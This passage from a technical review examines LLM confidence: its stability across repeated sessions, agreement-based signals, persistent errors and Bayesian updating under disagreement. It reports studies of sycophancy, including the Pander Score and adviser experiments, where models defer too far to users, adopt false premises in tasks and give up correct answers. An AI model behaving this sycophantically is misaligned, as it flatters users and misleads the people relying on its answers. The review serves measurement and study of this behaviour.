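Here $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between the questions' average confidences, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation within a question. A model that spreads its confidence widely gets a better ICC than one that uses a narrow range, even if both are equally steady:

| Spread within questions | Spread between questions | ICC |
|---|---|---|
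| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Whether an ICC of 0.5 is misleading depends on how the confidences are used, as with the low correlation between request formats. It makes the second model look worse than it is to a firm with a fixed threshold, but it is a fair warning to a reviewer who reads only the least confident answers. Averaging each confidence over five sessions would cut the noise variance to a fifth and raise the ICC to 0.83.

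Models differ greatly in how much of the confidence scale they use. On the 12 questions where Gemini 2.5 Flash reported almost nothing but 100%, Oliveira calculated that its confidence had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 15.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Oliveira didn't repeat the questions to measure noise, but if the noise had a standard deviation of 1 point for both models, the ICC would be about 0.49 for Gemini and above 0.99 for Claude.

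Repeated sessions also add less data than they seem to. Lin warns against treating dependent replies as independent. If a tester asks each of 200 questions in five sessions and the ICC is 0.9, the 1,000 replies give about as precise an estimate of the model's average confidence as 217 replies to separate questions would.

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, used both the ICC and test–retest correlation on nine models. Each model completed seven psychological questionnaires five times in Chinese and five times in English. Both measures were high for most models, with GPT-5.4 among the most consistent and Kimi-K2 lower. This is encouraging but only loosely relevant to confidence, because the questionnaires range from fairness to sadistic impulses, and most models strongly endorse fairness and reject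 sadism. These large differences between items raise the ICC. Confidence scores vary much less when a model puts nearly all of them above 90%.

### Repeated runs of AI agents

Some of the best recent evidence on repeated sessions comes from AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web searches, files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could and ran the reasoning models at their default settings. The agents also attempted five paraphrases of each task and rated their confidence when they finished.

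If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of its attempts at task $t$, its outcome consistency on the task is

$$(2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. The overall score, averaged over tasks, remained low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Weak models may also score higher because they fail more tasks every time. An agent that never succeeds gets a perfect score, even if it fails differently in each run.

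Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Prompt robustness, which is the success rate on paraphrased tasks divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1, varied considerably between models. Because it compares two averages, it can miss changes that cancel out, like those in the eight-claim example.

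Rabanser and colleagues measured the consistency of success but not of confidence. An agent that succeeds in three attempts out of five and reports 60% confidence every time has an outcome consistency of 0.04, even though its confidence is steady and matches its success rate. Low outcome consistency therefore isn't evidence of unstable confidence, though it is a problem for anyone who relies on a single run.

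In their data, a faulty answer key also affected calibration and consistency differently. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so only 26 remained. Leaving out the faulty tasks improved calibration more than anything else, but didn't reliably improve consistency. If an agent solves a task correctly five times but the key is wrong, it is marked wrong each time, so it looks overconfident even though its outcomes agree.

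Very few studies ask models for their confidence in the same questions more than once. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) does so in six rounds. GPT-3.5 was either right in all six rounds or wrong in all six on 88% of the questions, and GPT-4o on 92%. These percentages again describe correctness. The study also gives the models' average confidence in each round, but an average can stay the same while the confidence in individual answers changes. No published study seems to give an ICC for the stated confidence of a current model, though calculating one would only require asking a few hundred questions several times.

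### Agreement as a source of confidence

Suppose a model answers the same question in ten sessions. It gives answer A seven times and an incompatible answer B three times, each time with about 95% confidence. Its confidence barely changes across sessions, even though its answer does. Even if A is correct, only 70% of these replies are right, so the model is overconfident by at least 25 points on this question.

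The model's confidence in A varies widely across sessions. If its probabilities are coherent, it gives A 95% in seven sessions and at most 5% in the other three. If A gets exactly 5% in those three, the standard deviation is 41 points and the average is 68%, close to the 70% of sessions in which the model chose A. An overseer could use either the 68% or the 70% as a better estimate of the model's confidence than the 95% it reports.

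Ten sessions give only a rough estimate. If the model's true rate of answering A is 70%, the share of As in ten sessions has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so another ten sessions could easily produce five or nine As.

Even so, agreement can contain information that stated confidence lacks. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares the two on 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models and ten samples per question:

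| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, rescaled | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had twice the ECE of stated confidence, but it also had twice the resolution and a better Brier score. Stated confidence was well calibrated largely because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy after the researchers rescaled it.

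Meyer and colleagues found the opposite ranking with stronger models. For Claude Sonnet 5, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.937, against 0.790 for agreement with three additional samples. For DeepSeek Flash, the figures were 0.956 and 0.765. Three samples allow only four levels of agreement, and each model made fewer than ten errors, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Agreement probably helps most when a model's stated confidence hardly varies, and less when that confidence is already lower for doubtful answers.

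### Changing the prompt between samples

Sampling repeatedly from one phrasing shows only how the model divides its probability among answers to that phrasing. If a model answers A 95% of the time under one phrasing and B 95% of the time under another, a hundred samples from the first will almost all be A and won't show the inconsistency. Taking one sample from each phrasing would probably reveal it.

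In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an evaluator should spread a fixed number of samples over several paraphrases. They used the variation in meaning among the replies to predict errors. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, six samples from one wording gave an AUROC of 0.790, twelve samples from one wording gave 0.835, and one sample from each of six wordings gave 0.849. On Natural Questions, which is harder, using six wordings instead of one raised the AUROC only from 0.668 to 0.696. These results measure discrimination, although Cox and colleagues describe them as improved calibration.

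With twelve samples, using six wordings instead of one raised AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version of Llama 2, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the version with only its initial training on text. Training for chat may have made the model's answers more dependent on phrasing. All of these models are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on current ones.

Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, use misleading prompts instead of equivalent ones. For a question with a few possible labels, their method adds a distractor that favours one the model didn't choose, such as a statement that Wikipedia gives another answer. It then measures two things. $\mu$ is how often the model switches, with each switch weighted by its new confidence, and $\delta$ is how far its average confidence under distraction lies from the original. The reliability score is roughly

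$$\lambda=\frac{1-\mu}{\delta}.$$

The method multiplies the original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1, which it gets from $\lambda$ using a fitted curve. It can therefore correct overconfidence but not underconfidence.

Jawad and Caragea report that CaliDist cut average ECE from 23% to 7% across seven classification benchmarks and six models. Part of the improvement must come from the 200 labelled examples used to fit the curve. On a set of paired tweets, Llama-3.1-8B's original ECE was 0.135, and two standard methods reduced it to 0.037 and 0.043 with the same number of labelled examples and no distractors. CaliDist reached 0.025 in that comparison, but the main results list 0.070 for what appears to be the same setup.

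The distractors seem to add information. On four benchmarks, they raised the AUROC of Qwen3-8B's confidence from a range of 0.54–0.70 to 0.64–0.78, which rescaling the original confidence couldn't have done. But the method did little to improve the stated confidence of the two proprietary models. GPT-4o mini's average ECE was 0.119 before the correction and 0.109–0.122 after it, depending on the type of distractor.

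### Training a model to state its agreement

Repeated sampling multiplies the compute needed for every answer, so it would be useful to train a model to state how consistent its samples would be. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that reported near-maximum confidence 98% of the time. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, paired with the target confidence.

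The planned version of the experiment failed. It included only questions where the most common answer was correct, so nearly all the targets were high, and the model learned to report high confidence on every question. The AUROC of its stated confidence on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Cacioli then added the remaining questions, which wasn't in the original plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on randomly shuffled targets scored 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets.

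The trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% confidence and 77% of the time at 95%, which implies an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.18. Its accuracy also fell from 57% to 50%. The result shows that a small model can learn to separate answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't, but it doesn't show that the model can learn to state calibrated probabilities.

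Cacioli describes the targets as self-consistency, but they count correct samples, which requires an answer key. The ten-sample score, with its AUROC of 0.999, also depends on an answer key. A signal based only on agreement would treat ten identical wrong answers the same as ten identical right ones. Training on such a signal would teach the model to state 95% confidence in the mistakes it repeats most consistently.

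### Why agreement can't expose a persistent error

A persistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats when asked again. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$ in a new session. The share of sampled sessions in which the model answers $a$ is an estimate of $\pi(a)$. More sessions make this estimate more precise, but they don't show whether $a$ is true. If a model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, running a thousand sessions will only measure that 99% more precisely. A new session can remove the influence of an earlier conversation, but not a false belief that the model acquired in training.

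Models often repeat the same wrong answer when sampled again. Meyer and colleagues found that three additional samples all repeated the original error for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. In Cacioli's experiment, the model was right in all ten samples on 963 questions and wrong in all ten on 729. If it gave the same wrong answer every time on a third of those 729, about 80% of its unanimous answers would be correct.

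Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied persistent errors systematically. They counted an error as persistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's answer at temperature zero. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but persistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Larger models' remaining mistakes are therefore harder to find by asking again. (The samples used a temperature of 0.5, and a higher one would probably have broken up some of the agreement.)

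They then tested how well different signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs for four models on two question sets.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in meaning among samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
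| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for agreement follows almost entirely from the definition of persistent errors. These errors have complete agreement, so a correct answer can match their agreement but not exceed it, and the AUROC should be no higher than about 0.5. In the other rows, P(True) retains some ability to detect persistent errors, and probes retain much more, although they need labelled answers for training.

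The second model helps because different models tend to have different persistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a persistent error. Chauhan (2026) likewise concludes in *DECK* that when a model repeats a wrong answer with high token probabilities, neither consistency nor token probability can reveal the mistake, and an overseer needs an independently trained judge.

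A second model can't supply knowledge it also lacks. Chauhan gave three models 500 questions with no known answer, such as those in the SelfAware collection, and the models often gave confident, repeatable made-up answers. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.499 for the best agreement score and 0.483 for the best score from token probabilities. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.528, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

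## How far confidence should move when a user disagrees

Unlike a repeated question, a user's disagreement can be evidence, so it should sometimes change a model's confidence. The size of the change should depend on how much evidence the disagreement provides. A model is sycophantic if it moves further towards the user's view than that evidence justifies, and stubborn if it moves less.

### Bayes' rule for a disagreement

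Suppose a model is choosing between two options, A and B, and has 80% confidence in B. An adviser who is right about such questions 70% of the time picks A. If B is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which had a 30% chance of happening. If A is correct, the adviser is right, which had a 70% chance. Bayes' rule weights these chances by the model's initial confidence in each option:

$$P(B\mid\text{adviser picks }A)=\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}=\frac{0.24}{0.38}\approx0.63.$$

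The model's confidence in B should therefore fall to 63%, and its answer should still be B. If the adviser had picked B, its confidence should have risen to 0.56/0.62, or about 90%.

The calculation is simpler in odds. The model starts with odds of 4 to 1 on B. Disagreement multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, and agreement multiplies them by 0.7/0.3. On a logarithmic scale, these are steps of equal size in opposite directions, although disagreement lowers confidence by 17 percentage points and agreement raises it by only 10. This is why researchers often measure changes in confidence in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It also follows that, on a two-option question, the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, and that an adviser with 50% accuracy should have no effect.

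Suppose a model gives 1869 as the year the Suez Canal opened, with 90% confidence, and a user replies "I think that's wrong" without offering another date or saying how accurate they usually are. How far the model's confidence should move depends on how often users object to right answers and how often they object to wrong ones. If they object to 30% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, an objection halves the odds that the answer is right, and confidence should fall from 90% to about 82%. An objection from a tester who objects to every answer provides no evidence, but the model usually has no way to identify such a tester.

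Repeating an objection adds little evidence. If the 70% adviser picks A three times without giving a reason, the model has still received only one opinion, so its confidence should stay at about 63%. If a model treated each repetition as coming from another independent adviser, its confidence would fall from 80% to 63%, then to 42% and 24%.

### Why expected confidence should equal present confidence

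Before the adviser speaks, the model should expect disagreement with a probability of 0.38 and agreement with a probability of 0.62. Its expected confidence afterwards is

$$0.38\times\frac{0.24}{0.38}+0.62\times\frac{0.56}{0.62}=0.24+0.56=0.80,$$

which is the confidence it has already. This holds for any evidence a coherent reasoner might receive. A reasoner who expected to have 70% confidence tomorrow, on average, would have no reason to have 80% today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Large changes are still possible, but the reasoner shouldn't be able to predict their direction.

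He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, built a test on this property that needs no answer key. A model reasons about a question, and a second model reads the text and estimates the confidence it expresses at the beginning, $b_0$, and at the end, $b_1$. The researchers then fit a line to the results for many questions:

$$b_1-b_0=\beta_0+\beta_1b_0+\varepsilon.$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. It should be about zero, because a reasoner's initial confidence shouldn't predict how that confidence will change. With a slope of 0.1, a claim that starts at 80% moves, on average, 6 points further upwards than one that starts at 20%. He et al. call a positive slope "belief entrenchment", because reasoning then tends to push the model further in the direction it already leaned.

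The tests covered forecasting questions, opinions posted to an online forum to invite counterarguments, and whether an academic conference would accept a paper. The models reasoned alone or debated with copies of themselves. Entrenchment was widespread across models, subjects and prompts. On questions with known outcomes, more entrenchment was associated with worse Brier scores.

A positive slope can come from underconfident first guesses as well as from entrenchment. Suppose a model gives 60% to claims that are true 90% of the time and 40% to claims that are true 10% of the time. If it then reasons well, its confidence will move away from 50% in both cases, and the slope will be positive. The link with worse Brier scores suggests that underconfidence isn't the main explanation. Random error in the first reading can't explain the result either, because it pushes the slope down.

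A score of zero doesn't show that a model responds well to disagreement. A model that never changes its confidence scores zero, and so does one that loses 10 points in every conversation, because the constant $\beta_0$ accounts for the loss. He et al. studied how models reason, not how they respond to users. A test of how models respond to pushback should also measure whether each change in confidence is the right size.

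### An adviser with a stated accuracy

In the latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues could calculate how far confidence should move because the prompt stated how accurate the adviser was. The prompt described the adviser as another language model, but the researchers had invented it. They chose its accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no answer.

The researchers also varied whether the model could see its own first answer. In half the cases, the second prompt replaced that answer with "xx". This design wouldn't work with people, who can't forget on request what they have just said. The two displays, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy made 36 versions of every question. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, answered 2,000 questions in each version. The researchers measured its confidence from its token probabilities, after rescaling them to improve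 calibration.

The table shows, in percentage points, how far the model's final confidence in its first choice was above or below the level that Bayes' rule gives.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

When the first answer was hidden, confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after agreeing advice. In the earlier example, a ratio of 2.58 would lower the model's confidence from 80% to about 37% instead of 63%, so the model would switch to a less reliable adviser's answer. An average ratio can exaggerate the problem when the correct change is close to zero, as it is for an adviser barely better than chance, but the 30-point gap in the table doesn't have this weakness.

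Gemma's switching points show the same overreaction. When an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, Gemma changed its answer about half the time if its initial confidence was 77%. With advisers of 60% and 70% accuracy, it did so at initial confidences of 92% and 96%. By Bayes' rule, the switching points should have been 50%, 60% and 70%.

The prompt also said that the adviser was trained on the same data, so the two models would probably make some of the same mistakes. Suppose the adviser is right on 80% of the questions the model gets right but only 30% of those it gets wrong. The adviser's overall accuracy is still 70%, but when it disagrees, the model's confidence should fall only from 80% to 73%. If Gemma should have allowed for shared mistakes, it overreacted even more than the ratio suggests.

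Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect on Gemma. With no advice or other new evidence, it raised the model's confidence by about 21 points, and the model never changed its answer. The effect on switching disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Gemma then changed its answer in 33% of cases with the answer visible and 31% with it hidden. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports a similar bias in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

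In an ordinary chat, the model can see what it said earlier, so both errors apply. In this experiment, Gemma's attachment to its own answer outweighed its overreaction to disagreement. After opposing advice, it was about 9 points more confident in its first choice than it should have been under Bayes' rule, and it switched in 39% of cases, compared with 85% when its answer was hidden. The figure of 2.58 therefore doesn't describe what a typical user would see. A developer who removed only the model's attachment to its own answers might make it much too easy to talk out of them.

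Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also showed both errors. Kumaran and colleagues later published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but nobody seems to have repeated the full design on the leading models of late 2026. The adviser was another model, so the experiment doesn't show how models treat people. A visible answer might also raise the token probabilities simply because models tend to repeat themselves. Using stated confidence instead may not avoid the problem. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence reflects a model's commitment to its answer more than the chance that the answer is right.

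### The same opinion from a third party

A real user's accuracy is rarely known. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares how a model responds to the same opinion from a third party and from the user. The model estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a negotiation ending in a certain way, or of a judgment about whether an action is moral or culturally acceptable. One prompt gives no opinion, another says that a named third party believes the outcome will occur, and the last replaces the name with "I". The response to the third party serves as an estimate of how much the opinion is worth as evidence, and *BASIL* counts any further movement towards the user as sycophancy.

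They report average changes in log-odds. The table converts these into the confidence of a model that would have given 50% without hearing an opinion.

| Model | Third party believes it | User believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

The two Llama models practically ignored the third party but deferred heavily to the user. GPT-4o mini also moved 10 points towards the user, but it would have moved 8 points towards a third party. A test that compared only the first and last prompts would have counted all 10 points as sycophancy.

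Atwell and colleagues also checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. For an outcome $X$ and a piece of evidence $E$, they asked the model for $P(X)$, $P(E\mid X)$ and $P(E\mid\text{not }X)$, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what its confidence in $X$ should be after learning $E$. The model's actual estimates were typically about 30 points away from the calculated value, whether or not the prompt included an opinion. For most of these models, poor probabilistic reasoning was a bigger problem than deference to the user.

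The calculation leaves out the user's opinion, so a model gets no credit for responding to it, even if the user is reliable. It can also make sycophancy look helpful, because if a model's confidence started too low, a push from the user brings it closer to the calculated figure. Atwell and colleagues report that sycophancy tended to increase the error when confidence was too high and reduce it when confidence was too low. This result is mostly arithmetic, because they selected cases in which confidence then rose.

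They tried two ways of training Llama 3.2 1B to respond better. In BayesSFT, they took 600 cases in which the model's estimate without an opinion was closest to the calculated figure, and trained it to give that estimate whether or not the prompt included an opinion. In BayesDPO, they showed the model pairs of estimates and trained it to prefer the one closer to the calculated figure. Both methods reduced the error, and both narrowed the gap between the user and the third party:

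| Llama 3.2 1B | Third party believes it | User believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 76% |
| After BayesSFT | 66% | 68% |
| After BayesDPO | 57% | 67% |

After BayesSFT, the gap between deference to the user and deference to a third party narrowed mostly because the model deferred more to the third party. When Atwell and colleagues instead asked for five estimates per case, BayesSFT increased the model's total movement towards the user from 0.51 to 0.77 in log-odds, although the gap still shrank. These results come from a single one-billion-parameter model and may not carry over to others, but they show that the gap can shrink without the model becoming less deferential.

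More recent models distinguish between sources to some extent. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models new information that should make a conclusion more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. One prompt presented the information as something the model had learned, and the other began "Someone said that". Across 15 setups, which included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, confidence moved an average of 16 to 29 points in the right direction. In 13 of them, it moved 2 to 9 points less when the information was hearsay. That seems a small discount for an anonymous report, though Jhang makes no claim about the correct size because the data show only which direction confidence should move.

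Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four current models from OpenAI and Anthropic on exam questions. They added a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied the claim's source. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, as Atwell and colleagues also found. But they followed it far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, and more often as the source's stated accuracy increased. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually chose the source's.

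Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The models still followed the user's claim about as often, which suggests they were at least partly giving it too much weight as evidence rather than trying to please the reader. Both explanations fit the definition of sycophancy as moving too far, but they point to different remedies. If the problem is mainly the weight given to claims, training a model to seek approval less may not fix it.

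### The Pander Score

Models in these experiments give an answer or a number, but users usually get sentences. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure how closely the support a model expresses in ordinary language follows the user's apparent belief. They used 349 claims on subjects such as nutrition, history, politics and the paranormal. One is that daily social media use raises teenagers' anxiety and depression by more than a specified amount. For each claim, language models wrote about 32 messages from imaginary users, some sceptical, some neutral and some convinced. Botas and colleagues sent over 11,000 of these messages to each of 18 models.

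Two further models then judged how much confidence each message and each reply expressed. They estimated what a sincere speaker would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If $v$ is the user's apparent confidence and $c$ is the confidence expressed in the reply, Botas and colleagues fit the following line separately for each claim:

$$\log\frac{c}{1-c}=\alpha+\beta\log\frac{v}{1-v}+\varepsilon.$$

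The intercept $\alpha$ allows a model to find some claims more plausible than others. The Pander Score is the average slope $\beta$, multiplied by 100. At 0, a model's expressed confidence doesn't follow the user's at all, and at 100 it moves as far as the user's does. These were the scores of the leading models in August 2026:

| Model | Conversation | Assigned tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
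| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

If one user seems to give a claim 20% and another seems to give it 80%, their log-odds differ by about 2.77. GLM-5.2's score of 28 means that the log-odds it expresses to them differ by 28% of that, or 0.78. If it expresses 50% confidence to the sceptic, it will express about 68% to the believer. With a score of 70, it would express 87% to the believer. The effect is smaller in percentage points when the model's confidence starts closer to 0% or 100%. For example, a score of 28 would take it from 10% to only 19%.

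All 18 models scored higher when users assigned them tasks. Botas and colleagues give the example of a doctor who says a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. A model that would question the doctor's assessment in conversation may write the report without comment. Accepting a premise is sometimes fine, as when a student wants arguments for one side of a debate, so the researchers kept only messages where a false premise would matter. They also show that a model can do the task honestly. When a user asked for signs containing an exaggerated health statistic, Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 corrected it in the signs it wrote.

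The higher task scores don't necessarily mean that the models' own estimates changed. A report written for a client often expresses the client's view, and the judges score only the text. That distinction doesn't help the doctor's patient much, but it matters to an overseer who wants to use the text as evidence of what the model would say if asked directly.

The ranking of models is more reliable than the scores. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the user messages, and in conversation every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on GPT-5.4-mini's messages. Those differences are as large as many of the gaps in the table. A score near zero can also come from errors in opposite directions that cancel out. Claude Fable 5 scored 17 on moral claims and 11 on paranormal ones, but −8 on contested social science and −6 on nutrition, where it leaned slightly away from the user.

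The test uses single messages, so it can't show how a model behaves after it has committed to an answer or when a user keeps objecting. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest both would matter.

### When nobody knows how reliable the user is

It is hard to call an update too large without knowing how reliable the user is. In the two-option example, the correct confidence after a disagreement is 80% if the user is guessing, 63% if the user is right 70% of the time, and 31% if the user is right 90% of the time. A model that kept its answer and one that switched could both be responding correctly if they estimated the user's reliability differently.

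A model can do this calculation even when it is uncertain how reliable the user is. Suppose the user is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90% of the time or a guesser who is right 50% of the time. Their average accuracy is 70%, so the model's confidence should again fall from 80% to 63%. For a single disagreement, only this average matters. The dispute is over what average a model should assume, and the answer depends on the subject. A user is probably a better source than the model on what happened in their own kitchen this morning, and a worse one on the average effect of a drug.

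Kumaran and colleagues tell the model how accurate the adviser is. This determines how far its confidence should move, provided the model should believe the stated accuracy, but most conversations don't include that information. Atwell and colleagues only need to assume that the user and the third party are equally reliable. That is reasonable when the prompt gives no information about either, but less so if users tend to have first-hand knowledge of what they ask about.

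Botas and colleagues choose general claims about which a user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and discard messages that contain new evidence. The correct slope should then be close to zero, though not necessarily exactly zero, since even an unsupported opinion can carry a little information. Their results therefore apply only to such claims, and not to claims about users' own lives and work, where pushback is most likely to be right.

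The test by He and colleagues is the only one of the four that requires no assumption about anyone's reliability, but it can't show whether an individual change was the right size.

Models that ignore everyone can do well on several of these measures. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could get a good Pander Score. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that this is a practical concern. They compared how often models adopted answers suggested by the user with how often models adopted answers from a source that seemed trustworthy. In half of the cases, the model had initially been wrong and the suggestion was correct.

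| Model | Followed the user | Followed the trustworthy source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Measured by the middle column, Opus 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5. But it distinguished less between the two kinds of source, with a gap of 6 points compared with Sonnet 5's 20. It was less sycophantic because it changed its answer less often regardless of the source, even when it should have changed it.

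Attempts to reduce sycophancy had a similar side effect. Shapira and colleagues added instructions that warned models against deferring to the user and didn't mention other sources. The models deferred to users less, but they also followed trustworthy sources less often, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four current models). In open models, the researchers also removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy, which weakened the models' response to corrections from reliable sources.

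A test of sycophancy therefore needs a second test in which the model should change its answer. Evaluators could take questions that the model gets wrong and have the user either contradict it without giving a reason or supply a checkable fact that settles the question. A good model's confidence would change little in the first case and a lot in the second.

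## Whether confidence still predicts correctness after pushback

An evaluator needs only an answer key to judge whether a model's confidence is calibrated after pushback, but needs some idea of how reliable the user is to judge whether that confidence moved by the right amount. Zhang and colleagues introduced ECE@T to measure this calibration. ECE@1 covers only the model's first answers, and ECE@2 covers only the answers it gives after the user's first objection.

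A model can replace right answers with wrong ones after pushback and still have a perfect ECE@2. Suppose it answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. A user objects to every answer, and the model changes 40 of its right answers to wrong ones. If it now reports 40% confidence in every answer, its ECE@2 is 0, even though its accuracy has halved. If it had instead kept all its answers and raised its confidence to 95%, its accuracy would still be 80%, but its ECE@2 would be 0.15. ECE@T therefore measures how closely the model's confidence in its latest answers matches their accuracy, not whether it was right to change them.

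Models may be poorly calibrated after switching answers, because they tend to be confident in whatever answer they are presenting. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* presented each of a question's four options to models as their own answer. The four confidences should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure of confidence. A model with this tendency could switch from a right answer to a wrong one and remain about as confident as before.

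### Calibration after persuasive messages

Zhang and colleagues tested three open models on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. After the model's first answer, they sent a message chosen at random from eight kinds, which included asking "Are you certain about that?", calling the answer stupid, and claiming that most people would disagree. Only one of the eight kinds suggests a different answer. The table shows ECE on TriviaQA before and after the first message.

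| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.064 → 0.264 | 0.241 → 0.334 | 0.102 → 0.155 |
| Stated confidence | 0.220 → 0.417 | 0.436 → 0.582 | 0.264 → 0.309 |
| P(True) | 0.229 → 0.325 | 0.314 → 0.383 | 0.257 → 0.274 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.198 → 0.281 | 0.150 → 0.255 | 0.307 → 0.362 |

Llama's ECE rose by about 0.20 for both sequence likelihood and stated confidence. Many more of its answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so falling accuracy probably explains much of the increase. Rising confidence didn't reliably indicate a correct answer either, since 23.7% of the answers had changed from right to wrong in the conversations where Llama's sequence likelihood went up.

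Gemma's calibration barely worsened after pushback. Its ECE rose by about 0.03 on average across methods and question sets, compared with about 0.10 for the other two models. On Natural Questions, the calibration of its stated confidence and P(True) improved slightly, but both had an ECE above 0.4 before pushback, so neither was much use before or after it. The ECE of Llama's sample agreement hardly changed on Natural Questions (0.209 to 0.218) and improved on SciQ (0.330 to 0.301).

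These figures also depend on which answers draw objections. Zhang and colleagues objected to right and wrong answers alike, so a model that was calibrated at first could have stayed calibrated by ignoring the objections. Real users presumably object more often to mistakes. If they object to 30% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example, then of the answers a calibrated model gives with 90% confidence, only 82% of those that draw an objection are right, and a model that ignored the objections would be overconfident by 8 points.

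### How MTCal works

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network, MTCal, to produce a calibrated confidence at every turn. They proceeded as follows:

1. They held conversations of up to five turns about 800 training questions, sending random objections until the model changed its answer, and had GPT-3.5 mark each answer right or wrong.
2. At each turn, they sorted the answers into bins by sequence likelihood and calculated each bin's accuracy.
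3. They averaged the language model's last-layer hidden states over the tokens of the conversation and fed the average into a two-layer network, which outputs a confidence.
4. They trained this network to match the accuracy of each answer's bin, leaving the language model itself unchanged.

For $N$ conversations, where conversation $i$ has $T_i$ turns, the training minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\bigl(\text{acc}_{tk}-c_t^i\bigr)^2,$$

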